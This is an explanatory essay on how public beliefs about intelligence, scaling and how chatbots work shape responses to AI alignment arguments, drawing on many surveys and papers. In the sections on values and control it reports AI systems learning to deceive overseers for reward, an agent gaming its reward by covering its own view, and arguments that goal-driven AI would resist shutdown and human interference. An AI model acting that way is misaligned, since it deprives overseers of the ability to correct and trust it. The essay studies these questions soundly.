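# What the public believes about intelligence and AI progress, and how this affects responses to AI alignment arguments

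## What do alignment arguments ask people to believe about intelligence and scaling?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue only the goals its developers or users intend. Capability is what a system can do, whatever its goals, and is measured by the tasks it completes. Some researchers argue that a very capable system with the wrong goals could permanently take control of the future away from people. In 2023, a number of leading AI scientists signed public statements calling for more attention to such risks.

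*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions that pollsters and psychologists have asked the public about AI, from 218 studies dating back to 2014. Whether people find the alignment argument convincing may depend on beliefs they rarely have reason to state, such as beliefs about what intelligence is and whether having it makes a person or machine good.

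### The argument in five premises

The alignment argument has no standard wording. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a six-step version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which starts with the claims that powerful AI agents are feasible and that there are incentives to build them, and ends with the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A shorter version includes only the steps about intelligence, and for each step there is a lay belief that could lead someone to reject it.

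1. **Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many domains.** A person who equates intelligence with book learning, or with consciousness, may see nothing dangerous in having more of it.
2. **Machines can have far more of it than any human.** The belief that a computer only returns what people have put into it would block this premise.
3. **The rise may be fast.** Someone who expects slow, even progress will think that engineers have plenty of time to fix whatever goes wrong.
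4. **High intelligence does not guarantee good values.** Anyone who believes that a truly intelligent being would see what is right, and then do it, leaves the argument here.
5. **Many different goals give a system reasons to resist human control.** People who picture AI as a tool with no goals, or who trust the off switch, will find this far-fetched.

If all five claims hold, developers could build an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything, pursues goals nobody intended, and has reasons to stop people from correcting it.

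The first premise is closer to a definition than to an empirical finding. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summarizes them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In its formal model, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Intelligence in this model is how well an agent does across a great many such environments, most of them far harder than this game.

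The definition does not include feelings, consciousness or wisdom, and the reward can be for anything. The definition also sets no upper limit at human level. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and Legg and Hutter rejected that kind of scale for machines because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

Researchers do not all use the word "intelligence" this way. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and neighbouring fields between November 2024 and January 2025. When asked which criteria mattered to their own notion of intelligence, 86% chose generalization (handling new types of data and situations), 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning, and only 55% chose goal achievement. 29% agreed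 that the large language models of the time, systems trained on huge bodies of text, were intelligent. This kind of disagreement weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because someone who refuses to call any machine intelligent can replace the word with "capability" and go on to the second premise.

### How scaling works

Much of the current case that machines will surpass human intelligence, perhaps soon, is based on scaling, which means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models.

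A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. The loss is the model's average prediction error. Developers can scale up by increasing the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), or both, which increases the compute (C), the total amount of calculation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. For a leading system, this first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

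Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted the loss against each of the three quantities. It fell along a smooth curve each time, as long as neither of the other two held it back. The curve was a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor cuts the loss by a fixed proportion. For compute, with model size and data well chosen, they estimated

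L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Suppose a developer spends ten times the compute. The new loss is 10^-0.05 = 0.89 of the old one, a cut of about 11%. If the loss was 3.0 in the units Kaplan and colleagues used, the model had been giving the correct next token a probability of about 5% on (geometric) average. After the tenfold increase the loss is 2.67 and the probability about 7%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

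Kaplan and colleagues described diminishing returns and expected the curve to flatten eventually, because human language is never perfectly predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, includes that limit in the formula L(C) = L∞ + A·C^-α. No amount of compute can reduce the error below L∞, and only the error above L∞ follows the power law.

The exponent of 0.05 and the advice that came with it are now out of date. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model bigger, with about five times the parameters and only about twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that size and data should grow equally, so a tenfold increase in compute means roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with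 Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers who deliberately go far past that ratio, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run.

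According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI's gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from two sources other than model size. One is post-training, in which developers refine a finished base model, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. The other is compute used at the time of answering, when the system writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A system without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube", while a reasoning system went through "a pencil" and "a candle" before answering "a coffee bean". The 2020 formula describes neither source, so a slowdown in the gains from bigger training runs would not by itself mean a slowdown in AI progress.

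Scaling laws relate compute to prediction error, which members of the public have little reason to care about. Capability trends describe how the tasks that AI systems can complete change over time. They are usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rests on evidence published before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can accomplish doubles about every seven months, which means it more than triples each year.

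Diminishing returns on one curve are compatible with exponential growth on the other. Developers may increase compute so quickly that the error keeps falling at a steady rate, better methods can add further gains, and a small drop in error can be enough for a system to complete a task it used to fail. Kaplan and colleagues recognized this last possibility in 2020, when they compared the loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Neither curve alone establishes what will happen next, and extrapolating the capability trend requires assuming that its causes will persist.

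Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from stagnation to acceleration. It also describes present capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems excel on hard tests but fail at some basic tasks, and cautions that test results often overstate practical usefulness. Thorstad cites critics who doubt that systems powerful enough to disempower humanity could be built by 2070, the date in Carlsmith's version of the argument.

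### Values and control

More capability would be welcome if good values came with it, but according to the orthogonality thesis they need not. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its name and standard form. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. His examples are a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimal places of pi and another whose goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

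He acknowledged that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easily engineers could produce any one of them.

The natural objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truth and act on it. Many philosophers take seriously the idea that moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them. Bostrom argued that even if this is true, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such facts. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physically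 possible machines. Psychologists have directly measured how many people outside philosophy expect intelligence to bring morality with it.

The argument must explain how a system would come to have bad goals when its makers want good ones, because showing that this is possible does not show that it is likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers an explanation based on current training methods. Developers reward behaviour that looks right to them, so a system could learn to deceive them for a higher reward, or could learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Small cases already exist. In one that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and the agent put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry plants.

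Thorstad doubts that such cases grow into catastrophes. He points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He also notes that language models show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The exchange is decent evidence that developers no longer have to write a goal as a crude formula. It is weaker evidence about motivation, since a system can state what is right without being disposed to do it.

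The last premise rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps. Bostrom's list of such steps includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. The machine that calculates pi has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't calculate once it is off. It also has some reason to take more computers, which would let it calculate more digits, and to keep people from interfering. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent with strong rivals, for example, might lose more than it gains by expanding.

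Thorstad thinks the argument is weakest where it moves from what agents have reason to do to what they will do. The claim that many intelligent agents will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help with many goals, and the claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger again. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The dispute therefore depends on whether an advanced AI system would have other values strong enough to restrain it, which leads back to the fourth premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak, with demonstrations only in toy environments.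 The review was published before AI agents spread into ordinary commercial use.

Specialists dispute the second through fifth premises. These are open questions, so a pollster can't mark a member of the public wrong for rejecting one of them.

### How to read the survey evidence

Dreksler and colleagues warn that results in this field depend heavily on the question's framing, the sample and the date. People's thoughts about AI also differ from their feelings about it and from how they then act, and the vast majority of questions in the researchers' database concern thoughts.

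Sampling matters most when a survey reports a percentage. For a representative sample, pollsters select people at random from a nearly complete list of the population. With 1,000 respondents, chance will usually shift a percentage by no more than about three points either way. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, often from paid online panels. Pollsters can weight the answers so that age, sex and education match the census, but they cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as an interest in technology. Højer and colleagues also used an opt-in sample, recruited through mailing lists, Bluesky and LinkedIn. Their sample included 240 people who worked or studied in academia, and it excluded 86 people who started the questionnaire but did not finish it. The 29% who called current systems intelligent may not match the share among researchers at large.

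Two survey answers can be linked without one causing the other. If people who read a lot about AI are more worried than others, the reading may have caused the worry, worried people may read more, or working in software may lead to both. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read different texts, such as an argument about AI risk or an article on gardening. The groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute a difference in later answers to the texts if it is larger than chance would explain. Most such experiments record answers a few minutes after the reading, and only a second survey weeks later can show whether the effect lasted.

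Researchers often use Cohen's d to compare effects across studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals within the groups vary). If people who read an alignment argument average 55 on a 100-point worry scale, people who didn't average 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then d = 5/25 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen reader would be more worried than a randomly chosen non-reader about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the argument had no effect. With many thousands of respondents, even a much smaller difference will be statistically significant, which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

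## What do people mean by intelligence, and when do they credit a machine with it?

In the alignment argument, intelligence means the ability to reach goals, whatever those goals are. Most people learned the word by hearing it applied to other people, and in everyday use it covers more than getting what one wants.

For *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1981), the psychologist Robert Sternberg and colleagues asked ordinary Americans which behaviours they considered intelligent. The answers fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Practical problem-solving is close to what alignment researchers mean by intelligence. Verbal ability fits too, since speaking well helps with many goals. Social competence is harder to place, because it included admitting one's mistakes and accepting other people as they are.

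Some social skills are useful for reaching goals. A con artist, for example, needs to know what his victim hopes for and fears. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence would count that knowledge, but it would count kindness only where kindness helped him reach his goals. Someone who thinks of decency as part of being smart will therefore find "a superintelligent machine that cares about nobody" close to a contradiction. That person may simply mean something different by "intelligence", and needn't disagree with the orthogonality thesis.

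Sternberg's respondents were describing people, though, four decades before ChatGPT. Their answers don't show whether anyone applies the same idea to machines.

### Definitions of AI, and whether experts agree any better

Americans tend to define AI by what it is for. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys, one about AI at work and one about AI in daily life, that used both open and closed questions. Workers emphasized efficiency and automation, while the general public linked AI to various everyday technologies. The researchers judged these ideas to be nuanced but limited. People who trusted AI more also defined it more positively, so a definition may partly reflect how someone feels about the technology.

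Neither emphasis is close to the idea of a general ability that might one day exceed our own. But a person who answers "it's what does the scheduling at work" hasn't rejected that idea. They weren't asked about it and had little reason to mention it when defining a tool.

Researchers agree on the criteria for intelligence, but much less on which systems meet them. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, the choice of criteria hardly varied between fields or occupations. Respondents most often chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning, followed by acquiring knowledge (79%), solving problems in a familiar domain (74%), planning (70%) and perception (63%). Only 23% thought an intelligent system needed a body.

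Most of the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues endorse something like the sense of intelligence used in the first premise of the alignment argument, although only 55% selected goal achievement, the item that sounds most like it. The wording partly explains that figure. The questionnaire described goal achievement as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which a chess program does. Legg and Hutter had in mind an agent that copes with a wide range of environments, including ones it has never encountered. The closest items on the questionnaire were adaptability (making sense of new environments and handling novel tasks) and generalization, and both ranked near the top.

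About 77% of senior researchers and about 86% of computational linguists disagreed that the language models of the time were intelligent, while about 56% of students agreed that they were. Respondents also marked which items on a list of living and artificial things they considered intelligent, and language models ranked between ants and amoebas.

Between 54% and 59% of respondents said that current systems lacked each of the top three criteria, but only 32% said so for each of goal achievement and problem-solving. Apparently, people can deny that a system is intelligent without thinking it is bad at achieving goals. This evidence is a little weak, because respondents who left a box unticked did not necessarily think the models had that trait. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment as something language models lack, even though ChatGPT has no body.

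Thirty-five respondents wrote in their own criteria, particularly social and emotional traits. Højer and colleagues hadn't offered those as options, so nobody knows how many researchers would have chosen them. At least some researchers evidently share the everyday idea that intelligence includes getting on with other people.

### What changes when pollsters supply the definition

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the alignment researchers' definition of intelligence in a survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers, conducted between 8 and 30 May 2024. The survey was mainly about whether AI could have feelings and a point of view, but early in the questionnaire they listed eight mental capacities and asked for the earliest year in which at least one AI system would be more likely than not to have each. They described intelligence as being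 "capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments", nearly word for word the definition Legg and Hutter proposed.

Respondents could choose 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never". None of these options fits a guess like 2060 well, so the answers at the two ends of the scale are the most informative.

| Capacity | Public: AI has it already (2024) | Public: never | AI researchers: AI has it already (2024) | AI researchers: never |
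|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (achieving goals in many environments) | 59% | 6% | 40% | under 1% |
| Perception and awareness of the world | 25% | 18% | 41% | 2% |
| Having and acting on desires and preferences | 14% | 27% | 26% | 6% |
| Awareness of oneself as an individual | 11% | 31% | 8% | 14% |
| Having and experiencing emotions | 5% | 52% | 6% | 26% |

Most of the public thought AI was already intelligent in this sense, and they were more likely than the researchers to say so. Hardly anyone thought it never would be. The public was far more doubtful about emotions, and just over half thought AI would never have them.

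The same 801 Americans answered both questions. About 94% said that AI had or would have intelligence, and about 52% said it would never have emotions, so at least 46% (94 + 52 − 100) must have given both answers. These respondents could accept a machine that achieves goals in many environments but never has emotions. The share who gave both answers is probably higher, but Dreksler and colleagues did not report it.

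This differs from what Sternberg's study suggests, most likely because the respondents had a definition in front of them. We can't tell from this what they would have meant by "intelligence" without one, but it suggests that the broad everyday meaning isn't a fixed obstacle, since many people can set it aside when a questionnaire gives them another definition.

Other parts of the table show less support for the alignment argument, which depends on AI systems pursuing goals. Only 14% of the public thought that any AI system already had desires or preferences and acted on them, and more than a quarter thought none ever would. Someone can believe that AI is good at achieving goals and also that those goals always belong to whoever is using it.

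The researchers also asked a random third of each sample what a being needs to have agency, which alignment researchers use to mean the capacity to pursue goals. Among the public, 72% said free will and 43% said emotions, compared with 50% and 23% of AI researchers. Anyone who thinks that agency requires emotions, and that machines will never have them, has a reason to dismiss talk of AI agents with goals of their own. AI researchers who call a program that books flights an "agent" may not realize that many people will take this as a claim that it has free will.

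The public also seems to give intelligence more moral weight than the researchers do. A quarter of the public said being intelligent contributes "a great deal" to whether a being deserves moral consideration, compared with 14% of the researchers. Another 14% of the public said it contributes nothing at all, compared with 31% of the researchers. Respondents had already answered a series of questions about AI and experience, which may have influenced their answers to this one.

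The two samples have different weaknesses. The public respondents came from Prolific, an online panel of people paid to take surveys, with quotas to match the country's mix of sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers had published at leading AI venues in 2022, and only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation described the topic only as AI, so a special interest in machine minds is unlikely to explain who replied.

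### How people generalize from one ability to another

Outside questionnaires, people mostly judge AI by asking a chatbot a few things and using its answers to form an opinion about everything else it could do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure this step in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They called it the human generalization function, which describes how a person goes from seeing a model answer one question to a belief about how it would do on another.

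Their experiment used 16,347 questions from two standard collections of tests for language models. One covers school and professional subjects such as mathematics, literature, law and business. The other consists of tasks chosen because language models found them hard. Each trial had the same steps:

1. A respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. The researchers didn't name any model, so the reputation of a particular product couldn't affect the estimate.
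2. The respondent then saw a second question, along with the answer that a language model had given to it.
3. With that in mind, the respondent went back to the first question and either revised the estimate or left it alone.
4. The researchers subtracted the first estimate from the second.

In their notation, b(x | f) is the belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) is the same belief after seeing the model's answer to another question, x′. The quantity they wanted was the change:

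Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

A respondent who gives the model a 60% chance of solving an algebra problem might raise that to 75%, a change of 15 percentage points, after watching it solve a geometry problem. The respondent may well stay at 60% if the model instead correctly answers a question about Japanese literature.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs produced no change in people's judgments. People do not treat every success as a sign of general ability, which is some evidence against the idea that the public sees AI as one undivided intelligence. They seem to draw on some sense of which skills go together.

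This created a problem, because a survey full of zeros would reveal little about when beliefs do change. So the researchers ran the main survey in seven rounds. After each one, they trained a small language model called BERT on the answers so far and used it to predict which pairs of questions would shift people's beliefs. They then drew most of the next round from the tenth of pairs it ranked highest. Each respondent went through 15 pairs, and the dataset grew to 18,972 examples. The final test used 492 pairs, each rated by at least eight people, and the typical rater changed their belief on 43% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often beliefs change in ordinary life, because the researchers had picked the pairs to get a roughly even split.

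People's beliefs changed in patterns regular enough that software could predict the changes from the text of the two questions. BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted them better than larger and newer models did. Vafa and colleagues concluded that people generalize in consistent, structured ways.

### Why human-like expectations fail for uneven systems

People can have consistent expectations about what a language model can do and still be wrong. It is reasonable to infer one human skill from another. For example, anyone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because they had to learn it first. A language model doesn't have to learn subjects in that order, and its abilities can have gaps that no human student would have.

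Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus. Model B is therefore never worse than Model A on any question. After a short trial, a user correctly decides that Model A is only good for arithmetic. The same user sees Model B do well on multivariable calculus, decides that it can handle any mathematics, and starts giving it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

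Suppose there are ten questions of each kind, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer loses c points. The user gives Model A only the arithmetic questions, and it earns 10 points. Model B gets all thirty questions, answers twenty correctly and ten wrongly, and earns 20 − 10c points.

- If a mistake costs half a point, Model B earns 15 and is the better choice.
- If a mistake costs one point, the models tie at 10.
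- If a mistake costs nine points, as it might in medicine or law, Model B earns −70.

The better model is now worse for the user, only because of what the user believes about it. A user who knew about the gap would not have used Model B for single-variable calculus and would have earned 20 points regardless of the penalty for a mistake.

Vafa and colleagues found the same reversal with real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better than smaller ones when the researchers assumed mistakes did little harm. When they assumed mistakes did serious harm, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. People became overconfident about the largest models after only a short exchange.

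That last result comes from combining the models' answers with a statistical model of people's beliefs, not from observing people use the models in practice. The questions also had single correct answers, which isn't typical of how people use chatbots. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones have presumably closed many of the specific gaps. But the reversal depends on abilities being uneven in ways people don't expect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described AI capabilities as jagged.

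Mistakes of this kind can lead people to underestimate or overestimate AI when they consider the alignment argument. Someone who watches a chatbot fumble a simple puzzle may conclude that it is nowhere near doing advanced research, which would be a sensible conclusion about a human colleague. Someone else who sees it write a good legal brief may assume that it could run a law firm. The experiment gives a reason to distrust both inferences, but it measured beliefs about test questions, not danger, so it can't show which error is more common when people think about superhuman AI.

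### Which tasks people think require feelings

In a survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do each of thirteen tasks as well as a skilled human or better. By subjective experience they meant perceiving and feeling things from a point of view of its own. Respondents could answer that the task requires it, that it doesn't, or "I don't know". The results therefore don't show whether people think AI will ever be able to do these tasks. Roughly 418 members of the public and 283 AI researchers judged each task.

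| Task | Public: requires subjective experience | AI researchers: requires subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge in sentencing | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that moves you to laughter and tears | 51% | 30% |
| Compose music that evokes complex emotions | 46% | 27% |
| Teach | 38% | 23% |
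| Help run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Pass for a human in an online chat | 31% | 21% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 26% | 16% |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 24% | 13% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

The public's ranking seems to depend on whether a task involves understanding or caring about someone, and has little to do with how hard the task is in the usual sense. More than twice as many people thought that being a therapist requires an inner life as thought that developing an important scientific theory does, even though many humans work as therapists and few develop such a theory.

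More people think subjective experience is necessary for creating work with depth than for creating work that sells. Three pairs of tasks show this by keeping the medium the same and changing only the standard of success. Among the public, 26% thought subjective experience was necessary to write a best-seller, and 56% thought it was necessary to write a book that captures the human condition. For films, the share rose from 27% for one that fills cinemas to 51% for one that moves the viewer. For music, it rose from 24% to 46%. AI researchers showed the same pattern, with smaller increases of 10 to 18 percentage points.

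The two groups come closest to agreeing about science. The gap between them is 7 points for a new theory, 11 for a hit song, 25 for the therapist and 28 for the judge. In sentencing, most of the public apparently takes fairness to mean something other than applying the same rules to everybody, which computers ought to be good at. They may be thinking of mercy, or of understanding what prison would mean to the defendant, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

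People who say that a task requires subjective experience may still expect AI to do it one day. When Dreksler and colleagues asked half of the public sample for probabilities, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100. So a person may well think that a good AI therapist needs feelings and also expect AI to have them. The published results don't show how many people hold both views.

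The therapist item has become less hypothetical since May 2024. Dreksler and colleagues note that people increasingly use AI systems as companions, therapists and confidants. This popularity doesn't prove that the systems work as well as a skilled human therapist, which is the standard in the question. But if one ever did, the 68% could decide that therapy doesn't need feelings, that the machine has them, or that what the machine does isn't really therapy. The last response would protect their original belief from any evidence about performance, and people could respond the same way to every other task on the list.

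The bottom half of the table matters more for the alignment argument than the top half. Carlsmith and Bostrom worry about systems that gain resources and influence, and several of the listed tasks are of that kind. Among the public, 75% said that an AI system could accumulate vast wealth through strategic financial decisions without any subjective experience. The share was 64% for convincing a stranger online that it was human, 63% for developing a scientific theory, and 61% for devising a campaign to win votes and sway opinion. Many people who think that a machine without feelings would make a bad counsellor must also think that it could accumulate wealth.

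### Does a broad idea of intelligence make superhuman AI seem impossible or harmless?

None of these surveys directly tests whether people who count empathy or good judgement as part of intelligence dismiss warnings about superhuman AI, because none asked the same person about both. Such people might dismiss the warnings because they think machines can't have empathy and so will never be more intelligent than we are, or because they think machines can have it and so expect a superhuman AI to be superhumanly kind. The results from Dreksler and colleagues bear on both possibilities.

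The first half is logically valid. If empathy is part of intelligence, and the 52% who think AI will never have emotions are right, then AI will always lack part of intelligence. But this only settles whether to call AI intelligent. A person can insist that a machine will never be truly intelligent and still accept that it could plan better than governments, and the answers about wealth and political campaigns suggest that many people would accept something similar. At least 46% of the sample granted machines intelligence without emotions once they had the goal-based definition, so a broad idea of intelligence looks more like a misunderstanding that a sentence could clear up than a settled objection. Nobody has shown that clearing it up makes people more worried.

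The second half of the claim, that people expect a machine able to feel to be kind as well, has less support. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 59% of the public agreed while 14% disagreed. If people generally expected such machines to be kind, more should have disagreed than agreed. AI researchers leaned the same way by a smaller margin, 46% to 25%.

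Another item gives the hopeful view some support. About 38% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity, and 24% disagreed. The two results are compatible, because the second statement concerns what a system would be *able* to do, and a being that understands suffering may be better at both preventing and causing it. Neither item mentions empathy or intelligence, so someone who thinks intelligence itself makes a being good could have answered either way.

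One more survey experiment could test this inference directly. Researchers could ask people which traits belong to intelligence, then randomly describe a future AI to half of them as "far more intelligent than any human" and to the other half as far better than any human at science, persuasion, planning and making money. If the inference is right, the second description should cause more alarm, mainly among people who had listed empathy. If everyone reacted the same way to both descriptions, the everyday meaning of intelligence would matter much less than it seems to, and people must have other reasons for dismissing the risk.

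## How do people think AI systems work?

An AI system with goals that nobody intended sounds far-fetched to someone who thinks programmers specify everything it does. Few people have to explain how they think these systems work, but pollsters and researchers have begun to ask.

For many Americans, "AI" now means a product they have used or heard of. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand, and about 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), include 7% for images and videos, 6% for generative AI and language models, and 3% for search engines. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents,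 which carry out tasks by themselves and feature most in alignment arguments. People may know about more than the first type they name, but the results suggest that many who answer questions about "AI" have something like ChatGPT in mind.

### Looking up answers or predicting words

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults, weighting the answers to match the population. They analyzed respondents' attitudes and published the data. An independent reanalysis, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), reports what respondents thought happens inside a chatbot.

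Nearly everyone knew what chatbots are for: 86% said that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how they do it.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does AI do when someone asks it a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
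| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Random guessing among the four options in the second question would be right 25% of the time, so 28% correct is hardly better than chance. The margin of error is 3.2 points either way. But people weren't guessing at random, since nearly half chose the database and very few chose a human author.

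College graduates, frequent users of AI and the youngest adults (Generation Z) were more likely to know that AI learned from text. Older people tended to choose the rules written by programmers. Regular users of AI did no better on the second question, where 27% of them chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample.

Since 39% of respondents said that AI learned by reading and 28% chose word prediction, at least 11% must have chosen the first but not the second. They may think that AI stores the books it has read and finds the right page when someone asks a question, which is not how a language model works.

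A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose it is completing "The capital of Australia is", and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. If the product picks words in proportion to those probabilities, its answer will vary, whereas a database would return the same entry every time. One answer in ten will be wrong, and it will sound just as confident as the other nine.

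### How wrong is the database answer?

Chatbots that search the web do look things up, so the most popular answer deserves some credit. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates the language model from the product that companies build around it, and describes three places where the product's information can be:

- **The model's parameters** contain a compressed and imperfect version of the training text. They stay fixed while people use the model.
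- **The context** is the text the model is working from at that moment, including the conversation so far.
- **External stores**, such as documents and user profiles, lie outside the model. The product can fetch passages from them and add them to the context.

A chatbot without search relies on its parameters and the conversation, so the database answer is wrong unless the model is reproducing a famous passage it has memorized. When a chatbot does use search, the software sends a query and adds the results to the context, and the model then predicts the words of its reply from the whole context. This system both looks something up and predicts words, so a respondent who had to choose one option could reasonably have chosen either. "Exact answer" is still misleading, because the model writes the reply itself and can garble what the search found.

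Looking up information can greatly improve a language model's answers. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the online databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Some of the less popular answers are partly right too. The 23% who thought people typed in answers to millions of questions were exaggerating a real stage of training, in which developers show the model questions paired with good answers. The script answer has a counterpart in the official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, where Lin reports that filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite the model's replies on certain political topics.

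The survey therefore shows that few Americans think first of word prediction. It doesn't show that the other 72% have everything wrong.

Choosing the correct answer doesn't guarantee a good understanding either. Lin lists "just autocomplete" as one of six misconceptions because people who say it treat the way a model was trained as a limit on what the finished product can do. A system that only predicts words can still run a database query or send an email if the surrounding software treats some of those words as commands. Someone may dismiss the alignment argument because they know how chatbots produce text.

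Most Americans seem to know that chatbots make mistakes. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. About 74% agreed that a definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong, and fewer than 9% agreed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. *How do people think AI works?* warns that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database of verified facts will trust them too much. This may be true, but databases can contain errors too, so someone who believes this can still check the answers. The two papers surveyed different people, so their results can't show whether people who believe in the database trust chatbots more than others do.

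### How people describe AI in their own words

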